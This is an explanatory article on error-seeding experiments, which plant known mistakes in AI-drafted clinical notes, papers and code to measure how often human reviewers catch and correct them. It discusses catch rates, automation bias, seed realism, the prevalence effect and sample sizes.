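# Error-seeding experiments on how well people catch flaws in AI drafts

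## What an error-seeding experiment is

An error-seeding experiment measures how well people catch mistakes in AI-written drafts. The experimenter plants errors in otherwise good drafts, records the location and correct text for each one, and gives the drafts to people to review. The experimenter then counts how many planted errors the reviewers found and how many they corrected. The drafts can be computer code, clinical notes, contracts or anything else that a person should read before it is used.

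Much now depends on that reading. Doctors sign clinical notes that software drafted from a recording of the consultation, and lawyers certify filings that a chatbot helped write. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the rules and guidance on AI in the New York court system and found that they rely throughout on careful human review. Williams argues that, for legal work, there is no body of evidence on how often such review catches a wrong output.

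### One altered dose

Suppose a language model writes a discharge summary, the letter a hospital sends to the family doctor when a patient goes home. The patient is a 74-year-old man who was admitted with heart failure. The summary lists his dose of furosemide, a drug that drains excess fluid, as 40 mg once a day, which matches the hospital's medication chart. This summary is the *source draft*, the AI output into which the experimenter plants errors. The experimenter changes only the 40 to 80, then records the line, the false figure and the true one. The 80 is now a *seeded error*, an error planted on purpose whose location and correct form are on record.

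A hospital doctor receives the altered summary along with the chart and the ward notes, edits it and signs it. The experimenter then compares the signed text with the record. If the dose reads 40 mg, the doctor noticed the error and repaired it. If the doctor wrote "check dose" beside the figure, or changed it to 20 mg, the doctor noticed a problem but did not repair it. If the line still reads 80 mg and is unmarked, the doctor missed the error. The *catch rate* is the share of seeded errors that participants notice, and the *repair rate* is the share that they correct properly. The repair rate cannot exceed the catch rate, and it is a better guide to the dose the patient will take.

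If a doctor signs the draft without marking the 80 mg, the signed text doesn't show why. The doctor may never have opened the chart, or may have opened it, seen 40, and assumed the software was using a later order. The second case is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

The doctor may also change a correct date for a follow-up blood test. This is a *false correction*, a change or flag applied to something that needed none. The draft may also contain a *natural error*, one the model made without being asked to, such as stating that the patient lives with his daughter when, according to the ward notes, he lives alone. A comparison against the experimenter's record of planted errors does not detect natural errors.

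One doctor's review of one dose can't show how often doctors catch errors, so suppose that twenty doctors each review ten summaries, four of which contain one seeded error each. The other six are *clean drafts*, meaning that the experimenter planted no errors in them, though they may contain natural ones. The *base rate*, the share of drafts with at least one error, is 40 per cent if we count only seeded errors, and higher if any clean drafts contain natural errors. The *error density*, the number of errors in one draft, is one in each altered summary, again counting only seeded errors. Together the doctors encounter 80 seeded errors. If they notice 52 and properly correct 44, the catch rate is 65 per cent and the repair rate is 55 per cent.

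The altered dose is a *commission error*, something false or wrong that is present in the draft. If the experimenter had instead deleted the line recording the patient's penicillin allergy, that would be an *omission error*, something necessary that the draft leaves out. A reader can check a dose against a chart, but a missing allergy leaves nothing in the draft to check. Williams says that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. *For the record*, a review of voice-driven note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes the milder point that a reviewer has to recognise what is absent. An omission is an error only if the missing information was necessary, since a concise clinical note can legitimately leave out things that came up in the consultation, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

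In an error-seeding experiment, "commission" and "omission" describe errors in the draft, but in automation-bias research they describe errors made by the person using the AI. There, a commission error is accepting wrong AI output, and an omission error is failing to notice a problem that the AI missed. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, uses the terms in this second sense.

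### The missing denominator

Language models make plenty of mistakes unaided, but experimenters plant errors so that they know how many there are to catch. They need that number to calculate a catch rate, which is the share of errors caught. Anyone can count the mistakes a doctor corrects in an AI draft, but nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in open-ended output. Williams contrasts this with technology-assisted review, in which lawyers use software to sort a fixed collection of documents by whether they bear on a case. Because the collection is finite, one can ask what share of the relevant documents the software found. A newly generated brief is not part of such a collection.

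*To Err Is Human* (2025) is a study of an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The tool flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2 per cent. Checking the flags could not measure recall, the share of all the mistakes that the tool finds, because it did not show which mistakes the tool had missed. So the researchers injected 90 mistakes of their own, and the tool found 60 per cent of them.

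Experts compiling a list of a draft's errors would first have to agree on what belongs on it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited notes from three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations, and used AI models to judge each candidate error. When they varied the standard of judgement on a sample of the notes, the share found to contain a failure ranged from 28 to 97 per cent. With the model, evidence and settings held fixed, changing the instruction from strict to lenient raised the share of candidate errors upheld from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. Human auditors may be more consistent, but the human audits that Fox and colleagues compared did not report how much their own standards affected their counts.

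A human-written version of the document doesn't supply the answer key either. In their paper on LLM judges, Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against the transcripts of the same consultations. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note.

Planting errors avoids these problems because the experimenter only needs to know which errors were added, not everything that is wrong with the draft. Every participant also sees the same errors, so a difference between two reviewers cannot come from one of them getting easier ones. However, the detection rate covers only the seeded errors. False corrections are also still hard to measure, because when a reviewer flags a passage that nobody altered, the reviewer may be wrong or may have found a natural error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well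 Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers but did not measure false alarms, partly because the original papers had flaws of their own that nobody had assessed.

Software engineers faced the same difficulty. In 1972 Harlan Mills, at IBM, proposed adding known faults to a program and counting how many the testers found, to estimate how many other faults remained. In the version that Cameron (2013) describes in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, the engineer adds *S* faults without telling the testers, counts the number *s* that they have found by a given time, and takes *s*/*S* as the effectiveness of the testing so far. Medical editors applied the idea to manuscripts. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which 607 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors that the investigators had added.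 Airports use a similar method every day. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe systems that project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that when a screener spots one of these images, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictitious.

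### Audits, surveys and tests of AI reviewers

Much of what is cited as evidence about human review of AI drafts comes from other designs. The most common is to have people review the drafts, then count the natural errors that remain. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* used this design. After residents had edited AI-drafted and physician-written summaries of hospital stays, senior doctors rated the AI-drafted ones about one point higher for confabulation on a ten-point scale. These ratings describe only the finished summaries, so they don't show how much confabulation the residents had removed.

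*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the rate at which defective work gets through as *q*(1 − *s*), where *q* is the chance that a draft is defective and *s* is the chance that the reviewer finds the defect. Suppose an audit of finished work puts that rate at 3 per cent. If 4 per cent of the drafts were defective, the reviewers caught a quarter of the bad ones. If 30 per cent were defective, they caught nine tenths. The audit alone can't show whether the rate is low because the model produced few defective drafts or because the reviewers caught most of them. An experimenter who plants errors chooses *q* for those errors and can therefore solve for *s*.

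Auditors can also inspect the drafts before review and track what happens to each error, which comes closer to measuring how many errors reviewers catch. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found six omissions and one confabulation, a record of a splint and a dressing that no one had applied. Six physicians worked from the draft containing the confabulation. Five removed the false passage, and the least experienced left it in. This is evidence about a natural error, but it covers only one confabulation, and a catch rate calculated this way leaves out any errors the auditors missed.

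Surveys are weaker evidence still. The same six physicians rated the tool highly for consistency and coherence and expressed moderate concern about patient safety, but these answers don't show whether they would notice an altered dose. Williams borrows a distinction from human-factors research between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is what a person does with the output. Counting edits is better than measuring attitudes, but it doesn't give a catch rate either. According to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9.0 per cent of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes and left 14.9 per cent of the notes unchanged. The unchanged notes may have been perfect, or the doctors may have signed them without reading them.

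Error-seeding experiments are most easily confused with studies that plant errors to test AI reviewers. In Litvak's study, AI systems looked for 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71, all of them together caught 93, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions. In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and then compared critiques from CriticGPT, a model built to find such bugs. Because the trainers had made the bugs themselves, they could easily tell when a critique had caught one. These studies also plant errors, but their scores should not be used to estimate how well people would do. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single planted error. The judges picked out the flawed note in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was a commission, but in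 only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50. In the human study that they cite for comparison, physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it gives no reason to assume that people miss the same kinds of errors as AI systems.

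### Realism, frequency and transfer

The usefulness of a catch rate depends on whether the seeded errors are realistic, whether their frequency distorts reviewers' behaviour, and whether the result applies to natural errors.

A clumsily written planted error is easy to spot whatever its content. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had a language model write contradictions into research papers and asked human raters to assess 50 of them. The raters judged that 34 per cent did not cohere with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8 per cent sounded obviously AI-generated. A reviewer who notices an awkward join may find the error without checking any facts, and the catch rate will then overstate the reviewer's skill. Errors can also be too simple, so Litvak discarded a first batch that the AI systems found too easily.

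The frequency of planted errors matters because people who rarely meet a target tend to miss a larger share of the targets that do appear, which researchers call the *prevalence effect*. An experiment that plants an error in every second draft may therefore record better reviewing than the same people do at work, where errors are rarer. Lijo's model suggests that this could happen even to a perfectly rational reviewer, who spends less time looking when there is less to find. In his worked example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there, a repair takes ten minutes, and an error that slips through counts as a loss of 600 minutes. If 40 per cent of drafts contain errors, the best checking time is about 19 minutes per draft, which catches 98 per cent of the errors. If 4 per cent do, the best time drops to about 8 minutes, which catches 79 per cent. The model assumes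 at most one serious error per draft and a reviewer who knows the error rate, and its figures are not based on human data. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on briefs with nine figures each. When told that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, up from none.

Applying a result to natural errors requires a further assumption. According to Cameron, the share of seeded faults found can represent the overall effectiveness of testing *if* the seeded faults represent the actual ones. Litvak identifies two ways this can fail. The planted errors may be unlike those that occur naturally, or each may be realistic while the mix is wrong, with too many of a kind that is rare in practice. Fox and colleagues found that the thresholds they had set for AI judges on notes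 with planted errors did not hold on real notes from commercial scribes. A direct test would compare results on seeded and natural errors, but the total number of natural errors is unknown. OpenAI tested CriticGPT on both kinds of bug, but the natural ones were bugs that a previous trainer had already caught.

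## How the errors are made and checked for realism

Whether a seeded error can substitute for a natural one depends largely on how it was made. The most detailed published procedures come from benchmarks for AI reviewers, in most of which errors are added to human-written text. The same steps work for AI drafts meant for human readers.

### From source draft to answer key

The experimenter first chooses a source draft and checks it for existing errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that plants errors in research papers, used only papers accepted by a major machine-learning conference. In a weaker paper, a reviewer might report a genuine flaw and lose marks for missing the planted one. AI drafts haven't been vetted this way, so someone has to check each one against its sources. In the discharge summary, that check would find the false statement that the patient lives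 with a daughter. The experimenter can then correct the mistake or leave it in and record it as an error to catch. Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proofread the texts for *CLFEC*, a benchmark of errors in professional Chinese writing, before planting anything, and deliberately kept some of the flaws they found as recorded targets.

The experimenter then chooses an error type. A fixed list of types lets the experimenter report a catch rate for each, but some types won't suit a given draft, and some important mistakes won't be on the list. Instead of using a list, Xi and colleagues had a language model extract each paper's main claims and write one error to undermine each. By the same reasoning, the dose is a good target in a discharge summary because the patient's treatment depends on it.

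A seeded error can contradict other parts of the draft. If an experimenter changes a dose from 40 mg to 80 mg, but the summary later says that the patient takes one 40 mg tablet each morning, a doctor could notice the error without opening the chart. The experimenter has to change the second passage too, or accept that the experiment partly tests proofreading. Xi and colleagues let the model edit several passages to keep an error consistent. They then asked a fresh copy of the model to list every passage that the error affected, including passages that had not been edited. For instance, a new description of what an algorithm is for can make its stated complexity wrong.

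Those passages go into the answer key with the original wording, the altered wording, the error type and an explanation of the error. Kai and colleagues recorded the smallest edit needed to fix each error. When an AI proofreader proposed a sensible correction that the key lacked, their annotators either added it to the key or corrected the passage in both versions of the text.

A mistake in the answer key does more damage than a clumsy edit. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, points out that later checks can't detect such a mistake because they all rely on the key. Suppose a consultant had raised the furosemide to 80 mg on the morning of discharge, but the experimenter had read an older page of the chart. Every doctor who correctly left the dose at 80 mg would then be counted as having missed an error. The study avoided this risk in four of its six tasks by generating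 the documents with a script, which fixed the right answers in advance. It acknowledges that such documents are cleaner than real ones.

People who did not make the edits should check them before participants see them. Machine-learning researchers who checked a sample for Xi and colleagues accepted as real 53 of 59 errors generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 generated by GPT 5. The rejected ones mostly restated an assumption or limitation that the paper already admitted. If one in ten seeded errors is not a real error, an experiment with twenty will contain about two that no reviewer could properly catch.

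### Four ways to get errors

An expert who inserts errors by hand controls exactly what is wrong with a draft and can judge whether it matters. This suits short, formulaic texts such as radiology reports, into which researchers have inserted errors. Kai and colleagues used a language model for most of their errors but had people write the grammatical ones, because the model's were too hard to control. Working by hand takes a lot of expert time. Xi and colleagues describe an earlier study whose hand-made set contained only 13 papers, and *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) rejected hand curation in 30 languages as too difficult and expensive. The typical problem with errors made by hand is that experts may invent the mistakes people make rather than those a language model makes. A doctor asked for a dosing error may think of a misplaced decimal point, when a language model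 would be more likely to copy a dose from an out-of-date medication list.

Experts can also keep editing an error until an AI checker misses it, as OpenAI's trainers did with their bugs. This takes longer per error and removes the obvious ones, but it fits the errors to the checker's weaknesses. In Litvak's study the checker was weak on omissions, so a filter like this would tend to keep omissions and discard other errors that people find just as hard. Xi and colleagues automated this by having each model discard errors it rated too easy or could find itself. After all the filtering, 39 per cent of Gemini's errors were left and only 7 per cent of GPT 5's. A catch rate on that 7 per cent would describe errors that are unusually hard, at least for GPT 5.

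Prompting a model to insert errors, as experimenters have done with an AI text editor, takes far less work. The two models in *FLAWS* wrote more than 13,000 errors for 623 papers. Without specific instructions, though, models sometimes made superficial or stylistic mistakes, so Xi and colleagues had to specify in the prompt that the flaw be conceptual. Some models occasionally refused to write false science at all. *FRED* (2025), a study of errors in financial text, regards some systematic faults as inevitable when models insert errors, and it used three models to depend less on the tendencies of any one. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* reports that more than half of the errors GPT-4 inserted seemed convincing, which is a modest standard, and accepts that they may not replicate natural ones.

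Collecting real model errors and planting them in new drafts ought to give the most realistic seeds, but somebody has to find the errors first. Kai and colleagues tried to collect real mistakes from human writing before planting any. They ran three commercial proofreading products over 4 million characters and checked more than 16,000 candidates by hand. The professional texts yielded about four confirmed errors per 10,000 characters, too few to be useful. Editors had already corrected those texts, so raw AI drafts should contain more. Even so, a collection includes only the errors that someone found, which are probably the easier ones. Moving an error to a new draft can also make it less realistic. For example, the false statement that a patient lives with his daughter is plausible in a letter about a man whose daughter visits every day, but odd in a letter about a man with no children.

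In *Mycelium*, a review of benchmarks for detecting false AI output, Belikova and Rykov (2026) describe a category between natural and synthetic errors, in which a model makes its own mistakes under conditions arranged to bring them out. For example, an experimenter could have the model write a summary from last month's medication chart. The wrong dose would then be the model's own error and would fit the rest of the summary. The experimenter would know roughly where to look for it, but the circumstances would still be artificial.

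### A design for scientific papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, specify their seeding in unusual detail. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and made four versions of each: one clean copy and three with errors. Each altered copy contains one error of each of four types, and each error is subtle, clear or blatant. Across the three copies, every type appears once at every severity, which makes twelve errors per paper. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for its three mathematical errors, so the total is 357 instead of 360. These are some of their examples:

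| Error type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A quoted result of 14.3 per cent becomes 16.5 | An observational finding becomes a prediction from simulations | A cited upper bound becomes a lower bound |
| Numerics | 0.34 in the abstract becomes 0.35 | −1.5 in the abstract becomes −5.1 | Two parts of a whole add up to 115 per cent |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A sum becomes a product | A new term has the wrong units |
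| General issues | "Effect" becomes "affect" | An "expanding" phase becomes "contracting" in one place | The abstract contradicts the body |

Zubeldia and colleagues spread the errors over three copies of a paper, which keeps the number in each copy low and, in their view, closer to that in a typical paper. A fourth, clean copy shows what reviewers flag when no errors have been planted. Their reviewers were AI systems, which could read each version without remembering the others. A person would recognise the text from one copy to the next, so an experiment with people would need different readers for each version.

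A language model proposed each edit, working from the paper's source files and a description of one of 33 error sub-types. A program then accepted the edit only if the passage to be replaced occurred exactly once, the new text differed from the old, the citation labels were intact and the altered paper still compiled. These checks guarantee that the change is in the paper at the recorded place, but not that a reader could find the error. In one of the subtle examples, the edit changes the number of galaxies in a table row from 47,279 to 47,269, and the stated conflict is with the abstract, which gives the whole sample as about 290,000. Reviewers can't detect a difference of ten from a rounded total, so they could catch this error only if the paper gives an exact figure elsewhere.

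Zubeldia and colleagues caution that their taxonomy may not reflect how errors are naturally distributed in papers. A match is unlikely, because their schedule gives nearly every paper as many reversed conclusions as typos. Equal numbers are useful for comparing catch rates between types, but calculating a single overall rate would require weighting each type by how often it occurs in real papers.

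### How seeds differ from natural errors

An error's severity is easily confused with how hard it is to spot, and both differ from the harm it could do. On the machine-learning papers, the AI reviewers caught 71 per cent of the subtle general issues, 45 per cent of the clear ones and 81 per cent of the blatant ones. Zubeldia and colleagues explain the lower rate for clear issues by saying that a typo, which counts as subtle, is easier to spot than a mismatch between methods and results. Changing the furosemide dose from 40 mg to 400 mg would be more dangerous than changing it to 80 mg, but also easier to notice. An experiment that seeds only severe errors may therefore overstate how well reviewers deal with the moderate errors that models make more often.

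Seeded errors also tend to be confined to one place, and the validator for the scientific papers accepts only a single, self-contained edit. When a model misinterprets its source, the error may run through the whole draft, so that a wrong diagnosis comes with the matching treatment and follow-up. The reader then has more chances to notice the error but fewer contradictions that would reveal it. Some natural errors may not resemble local edits. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English machine translation, cites an argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that real translation hallucinations differ fundamentally from synthetic ones. The real ones include output completely detached from the source text, whereas researchers had been making synthetic ones by corrupting good sentences.

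Natural errors also tend to be more plausible than deliberately inserted ones. A language model builds its text from words that are probable in context, so its mistakes usually read smoothly. An inserted error may not, as the raters in *Beyond Imitation* found.

Whether a reader can detect the error from the draft alone also matters. Xi and colleagues required errors that a reader could detect from the text, while the altered furosemide dose is visible only to someone who opens the chart. The citation errors of Zubeldia and colleagues included both kinds. An AI model classified 14 of the 45 machine learning errors, but only 4 of the 45 astrophysics errors, as ones that a reader who knew the field could reject without opening the cited paper. Three AI reviewers with no access to the cited papers caught 47.4 per cent of the machine learning errors and 16.7 per cent of the astrophysics errors.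 The larger share of machine learning errors that could be rejected without the cited paper explained about a quarter of that gap. An experimenter who plants mostly errors that can be detected from the draft will learn how carefully people read, but very little about whether they check the sources.

### Twenty seeds for patient messages

An experimenter who wants the types of seeded error to match those that occur naturally needs a count of natural errors by type. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides one for the replies that a language model drafts to patients' online questions at Stanford Health Care. Physicians and researchers wrote a first list of errors. A second model applied the list to 1,000 messages, comparing each draft with the reply the clinician sent, and proposed codes for errors the list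 didn't cover. A physician then reorganised the result into a taxonomy of 59 error codes in five broad domains.

A physician then used it to label 100 drafts and found at least one error in 57 of them. An AI checker that could consult similar past messages labelled the same drafts. The table shows how many drafts the physician and the checker each marked in each domain, and how an experimenter would divide 20 seeded errors among the domains in the same proportions.

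| Domain | Physician: drafts marked | Physician: seeds | AI checker: drafts marked | AI checker: seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 54 | 15 | 36 | 9 |
| Communication quality and readability | 16 | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| Bias and stigmatisation | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Accessibility | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy and security | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 73 | 20 | 79 | 20 |

The physician's marks add up to 73, with 54 in clinical reasoning, so that domain's proportional share of the 20 seeds is 14.8. The shares for communication, bias and accessibility are 4.4, 0.5 and 0.3. Rounding each share down assigns 18 seeds, and the remaining two go to clinical reasoning and bias, which have the largest fractions left over.

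The two mixes differ greatly even though they come from the same drafts. The physician's is the better basis, because the AI checker often called straightforward instructions ambiguous and overlooked breaches of the clinic's own procedures. But it rests on one physician's judgement and a skewed sample. Chen and colleagues took half of the 100 drafts from those an AI checker had flagged, although the two versions of the checker flagged only 20 and 22 per cent of the full set of 1,570. The mix therefore leans towards errors that an AI system can detect, and 57 per cent is not the natural error rate. The domains also don't determine which specific errors to plant. The 15 clinical seeds still have to be divided among individual codes, and the physician assigned only 102 codes, an average of fewer than two for each of the 59.

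The experimenter must also decide which drafts the seeded errors should match. Clinicians used only 132 of the 1,570 drafts. By the AI checker's count, the used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each and the discarded ones 0.69. Wrong names and unanswered questions were more common in the discarded drafts, while subtle clinical errors, such as failing to tell the patient to seek urgent care, made up a larger share of the errors in the used ones. If participants have to edit every draft, seeded errors that match all 1,570 drafts will include many that would have led them to discard the draft at work.

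### Testing for realism

The most direct test is to show experts seeded and natural errors without telling them which are which. Kai and colleagues gave two annotators 200 planted errors and 200 real ones, with equal numbers of each type. Both annotators judged 71.5 per cent of the planted errors to be natural, compared with 89.5 and 79.5 per cent of the real ones, a gap of 18 points for one annotator and 8 for the other. Using equal numbers of each type made the comparison fair, but it prevented the test from showing whether the mix of error types was realistic. An expert who is shown an error directly also can't easily judge how likely a colleague would be to miss it on a full page.

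A classifier, a program trained to tell edited drafts from unedited ones, may pick up traces that experts overlook. If it does much better than chance on new drafts, it could be detecting the errors themselves, which is harmless, or the style of the edits. The same ambiguity arose in *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), where a language model had written every false version of the news stories and people had written every true one. A detector could score well just by recognising machine prose. The detectors also did well on false stories that had really circulated, but further analysis showed that they were responding to machine style as well as to falsehood, to a degree that varied by model. An experimenter can reduce the problem by having the same editor make harmless changes to the clean drafts. A classifier's failure proves less, because the classifier may be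 too weak, and a doctor may not notice a trace that a program can find.

*HalluPeer* (2026) offers some evidence in favour of using errors written by models. Its detectors were trained on false statements that one model had inserted into peer reviews, and they did almost as well on insertions by two other models, so they had not just learned patterns specific to one model. One detector also found all 20 genuine false statements that annotators had identified in 1,161 real reviews. However, its false-positive rate was 22.1 per cent, and a detector that flags so often would catch many false statements regardless of what it had learned.

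*Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) tested whether generated errors in data tables were as hard to detect as real ones, rather than whether they looked real. Three error-detection programs scored about the same on both. The same test with human reviewers would be more informative than any rating of realism, but it would require counting the natural errors, which can't be done.

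Comparing how often each type of error occurs in the planted and real sets shows whether the mix is realistic. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) planted four kinds of language mistake in proportion to their shares in collections of real learners' English. The individual errors can still be unconvincing even when the mix is right, and the observed frequencies leave out errors nobody found. Even a close match in content may not make two sets of errors interchangeable. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 calculations in which a model had gone wrong and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in each. These included nearly all of the model's own errors, word for word, yet training models on such errors did not teach them to correct themselves. That result is about training models, so it is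 only a warning for experiments on people.

### Why omissions are harder

*DOCR-Inspector* (2025), a study of software that converts document images into text, creates omissions by deleting whatever lies between two randomly chosen punctuation marks. In a clinical letter, a random cut may remove something nobody needed or leave a sentence that visibly breaks off. A penicillin allergy is a better target, provided that experts agree the letter needs it. But a later line may explain that the patient was given doxycycline for a chest infection because of the allergy. If the experimenter leaves that line in, readers can still learn of the allergy. If the experimenter removes the explanation too, the letter has a second gap, and the experimenter must decide whether the answer key counts it separately.

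Removing words doesn't always produce an omission error. One edit by Zubeldia and colleagues cuts "for several leptonic channels" from a statement about limits on dark matter, so the limits appear to apply to every channel. This is a commission error because the edit leaves an overstated claim that the reader can check against the cited paper.

The omissions that matter most may be things the model never wrote. Chen and colleagues note that clinicians find missing safety advice hard to catch because they have to think beyond the patient's question. To seed such an error, the experimenter has to start with a draft that includes the advice and delete it. That draft may differ in other ways from one in which the model left the advice out.

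Omissions are also harder to score. Xi and colleagues count an error as found when the passage a reviewer returns matches a passage in the key, but an omission leaves no altered passage to return. A doctor might restore the allergy under a different heading, or write "allergies?" in the margin. Another might add it out of habit, without noticing that the draft lacked it. The key for an omission therefore has to specify what information the finished letter must contain, in any place or wording, and which partial additions are enough.

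## How many errors to plant and what to tell participants

An experimenter with 100 discharge summaries and twenty errors to plant can put one error in each of twenty summaries, for a base rate of 20 per cent and an error density of one. Another option is to put four errors in each of five summaries, for a base rate of 5 per cent and a density of four. The doctors meet twenty errors in both cases, but they may read the summaries differently.

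The base rate affects what a doctor expects on opening the next draft, and density affects how the doctor reads after finding an error. Radiologists use the term *satisfaction of search* for missing a second abnormality after finding a first. *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* lists three early theories of why it happens: the searcher is satisfied and stops, keeps looking but only for more of the same, or has used up attention on the first find. Doctors who stop will miss any errors later in the draft. Those who look for more of the same will catch a second wrong dose and miss a deleted allergy. Density could also help, because a doctor who finds two wrong doses may stop trusting the draft and check every line. Either way, the chance of catching one error depends on the others in the draft, so four errors in one draft provide less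 information than four errors in four drafts.

A long run of good drafts can build trust, but it can also bore people, and the two effects are hard to tell apart. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the displays for some people and 50 per cent for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked people whether they had just been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses at the lower rate. The measure relies on people's own reports, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a doctor who misses the twentieth error has come to trust the software.

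### The prevalence effect in the laboratory

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) is the standard demonstration that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants looked for a tool in cluttered pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

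Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the comparison with twenty young adults, who looked for a tool among photographs of toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Tools appeared in 50, 10 or 2 per cent of the displays, and ten participants missed 10, 19 and 31 per cent of them respectively. The other ten, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed only 4, 10 and 10 per cent. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many misses were response errors, in which people noticed the tool just after answering that there wasn't one. They suggested that experimenters who study correctable searches might safely inflate the number of targets.

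That would be convenient here, because a doctor can go back to a line before signing the letter. But the group had only ten people, and their miss rate still more than doubled between the highest base rate and the lowest. The increase was not statistically significant, but with so few people, that is weak evidence that the effect had disappeared.

Later work has mostly confirmed the effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between base rates of 40 to 60 per cent and base rates of 1 to 30 per cent. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other things did not reliably change. Suppose a reviewer flags 90 per cent of wrong passages and 10 per cent of sound ones, then becomes more cautious by 0.8 of a standard deviation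 without getting worse at telling the two apart. Under the usual statistical model, the reviewer would then flag about 68 per cent of wrong passages and 2 per cent of sound ones, which means missing about three times as many errors but making far fewer false corrections.

Caruso and colleagues caution that the published effect may be too large. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, a sign of possible publication bias. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had enough data to include.

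Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in ordinary clinic work than when cancers were common. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses when abnormalities were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

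The frequency of each kind of error may matter as well as the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a phone game who screened baggage for 78 illegal items found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If an experimenter plants fifteen clinical errors and one privacy error, participants may therefore be more likely to miss the privacy error because it is rarer, whatever the overall error rate.

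None of this shows how large the effect is in text or code review. The comparisons that Caruso and colleagues pooled used medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and single letters, but no prose or code. The effect could be smaller when people review drafts. Reviewing a draft takes minutes, so slips of the hand should matter less. Reviewers also seldom learn straight away whether they were right, and in the pooled studies the shift was larger when people received feedback after every answer. But the effect could also be larger, because a doctor who expects no errors can decide not to open the chart, while someone searching a single picture has no such step to skip. Reviewers of text are probably subject to the effect too, but their misses won't necessarily rise from 7 to 30 per cent.

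### The cost of a realistic base rate

Suppose the catch rate is near 50 per cent and the experimenter wants to estimate it to within 10 points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence. The number of encounters needed, where an encounter is one participant reading one seeded error, is

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96.

The number of draft reviews needed to produce 96 encounters depends on the base rate. The table assumes one error per altered draft and ten minutes per review.

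| Base rate | Draft reviews | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 4,800 | 800 hours |
| 5 per cent | 1,920 | 320 hours |
| 4 drafts in 18 | 432 | 72 hours |
| 50 per cent | 192 | 32 hours |

The figure of 96 assumes that every encounter is independent, but a careful doctor tends to catch most errors and a careless one tends to miss them. A second encounter with the same doctor therefore adds less information than an encounter with a new one. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors each doctor meets and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same doctor. If *ρ* is 0.1, doctors who meet four errors each must supply about 125 encounters between them, and doctors who meet 24 each must supply about 317. Results for the same error are also correlated, so if every doctor reads the same four altered letters, recruiting more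 doctors gives a precise catch rate for those four errors but little information about others.

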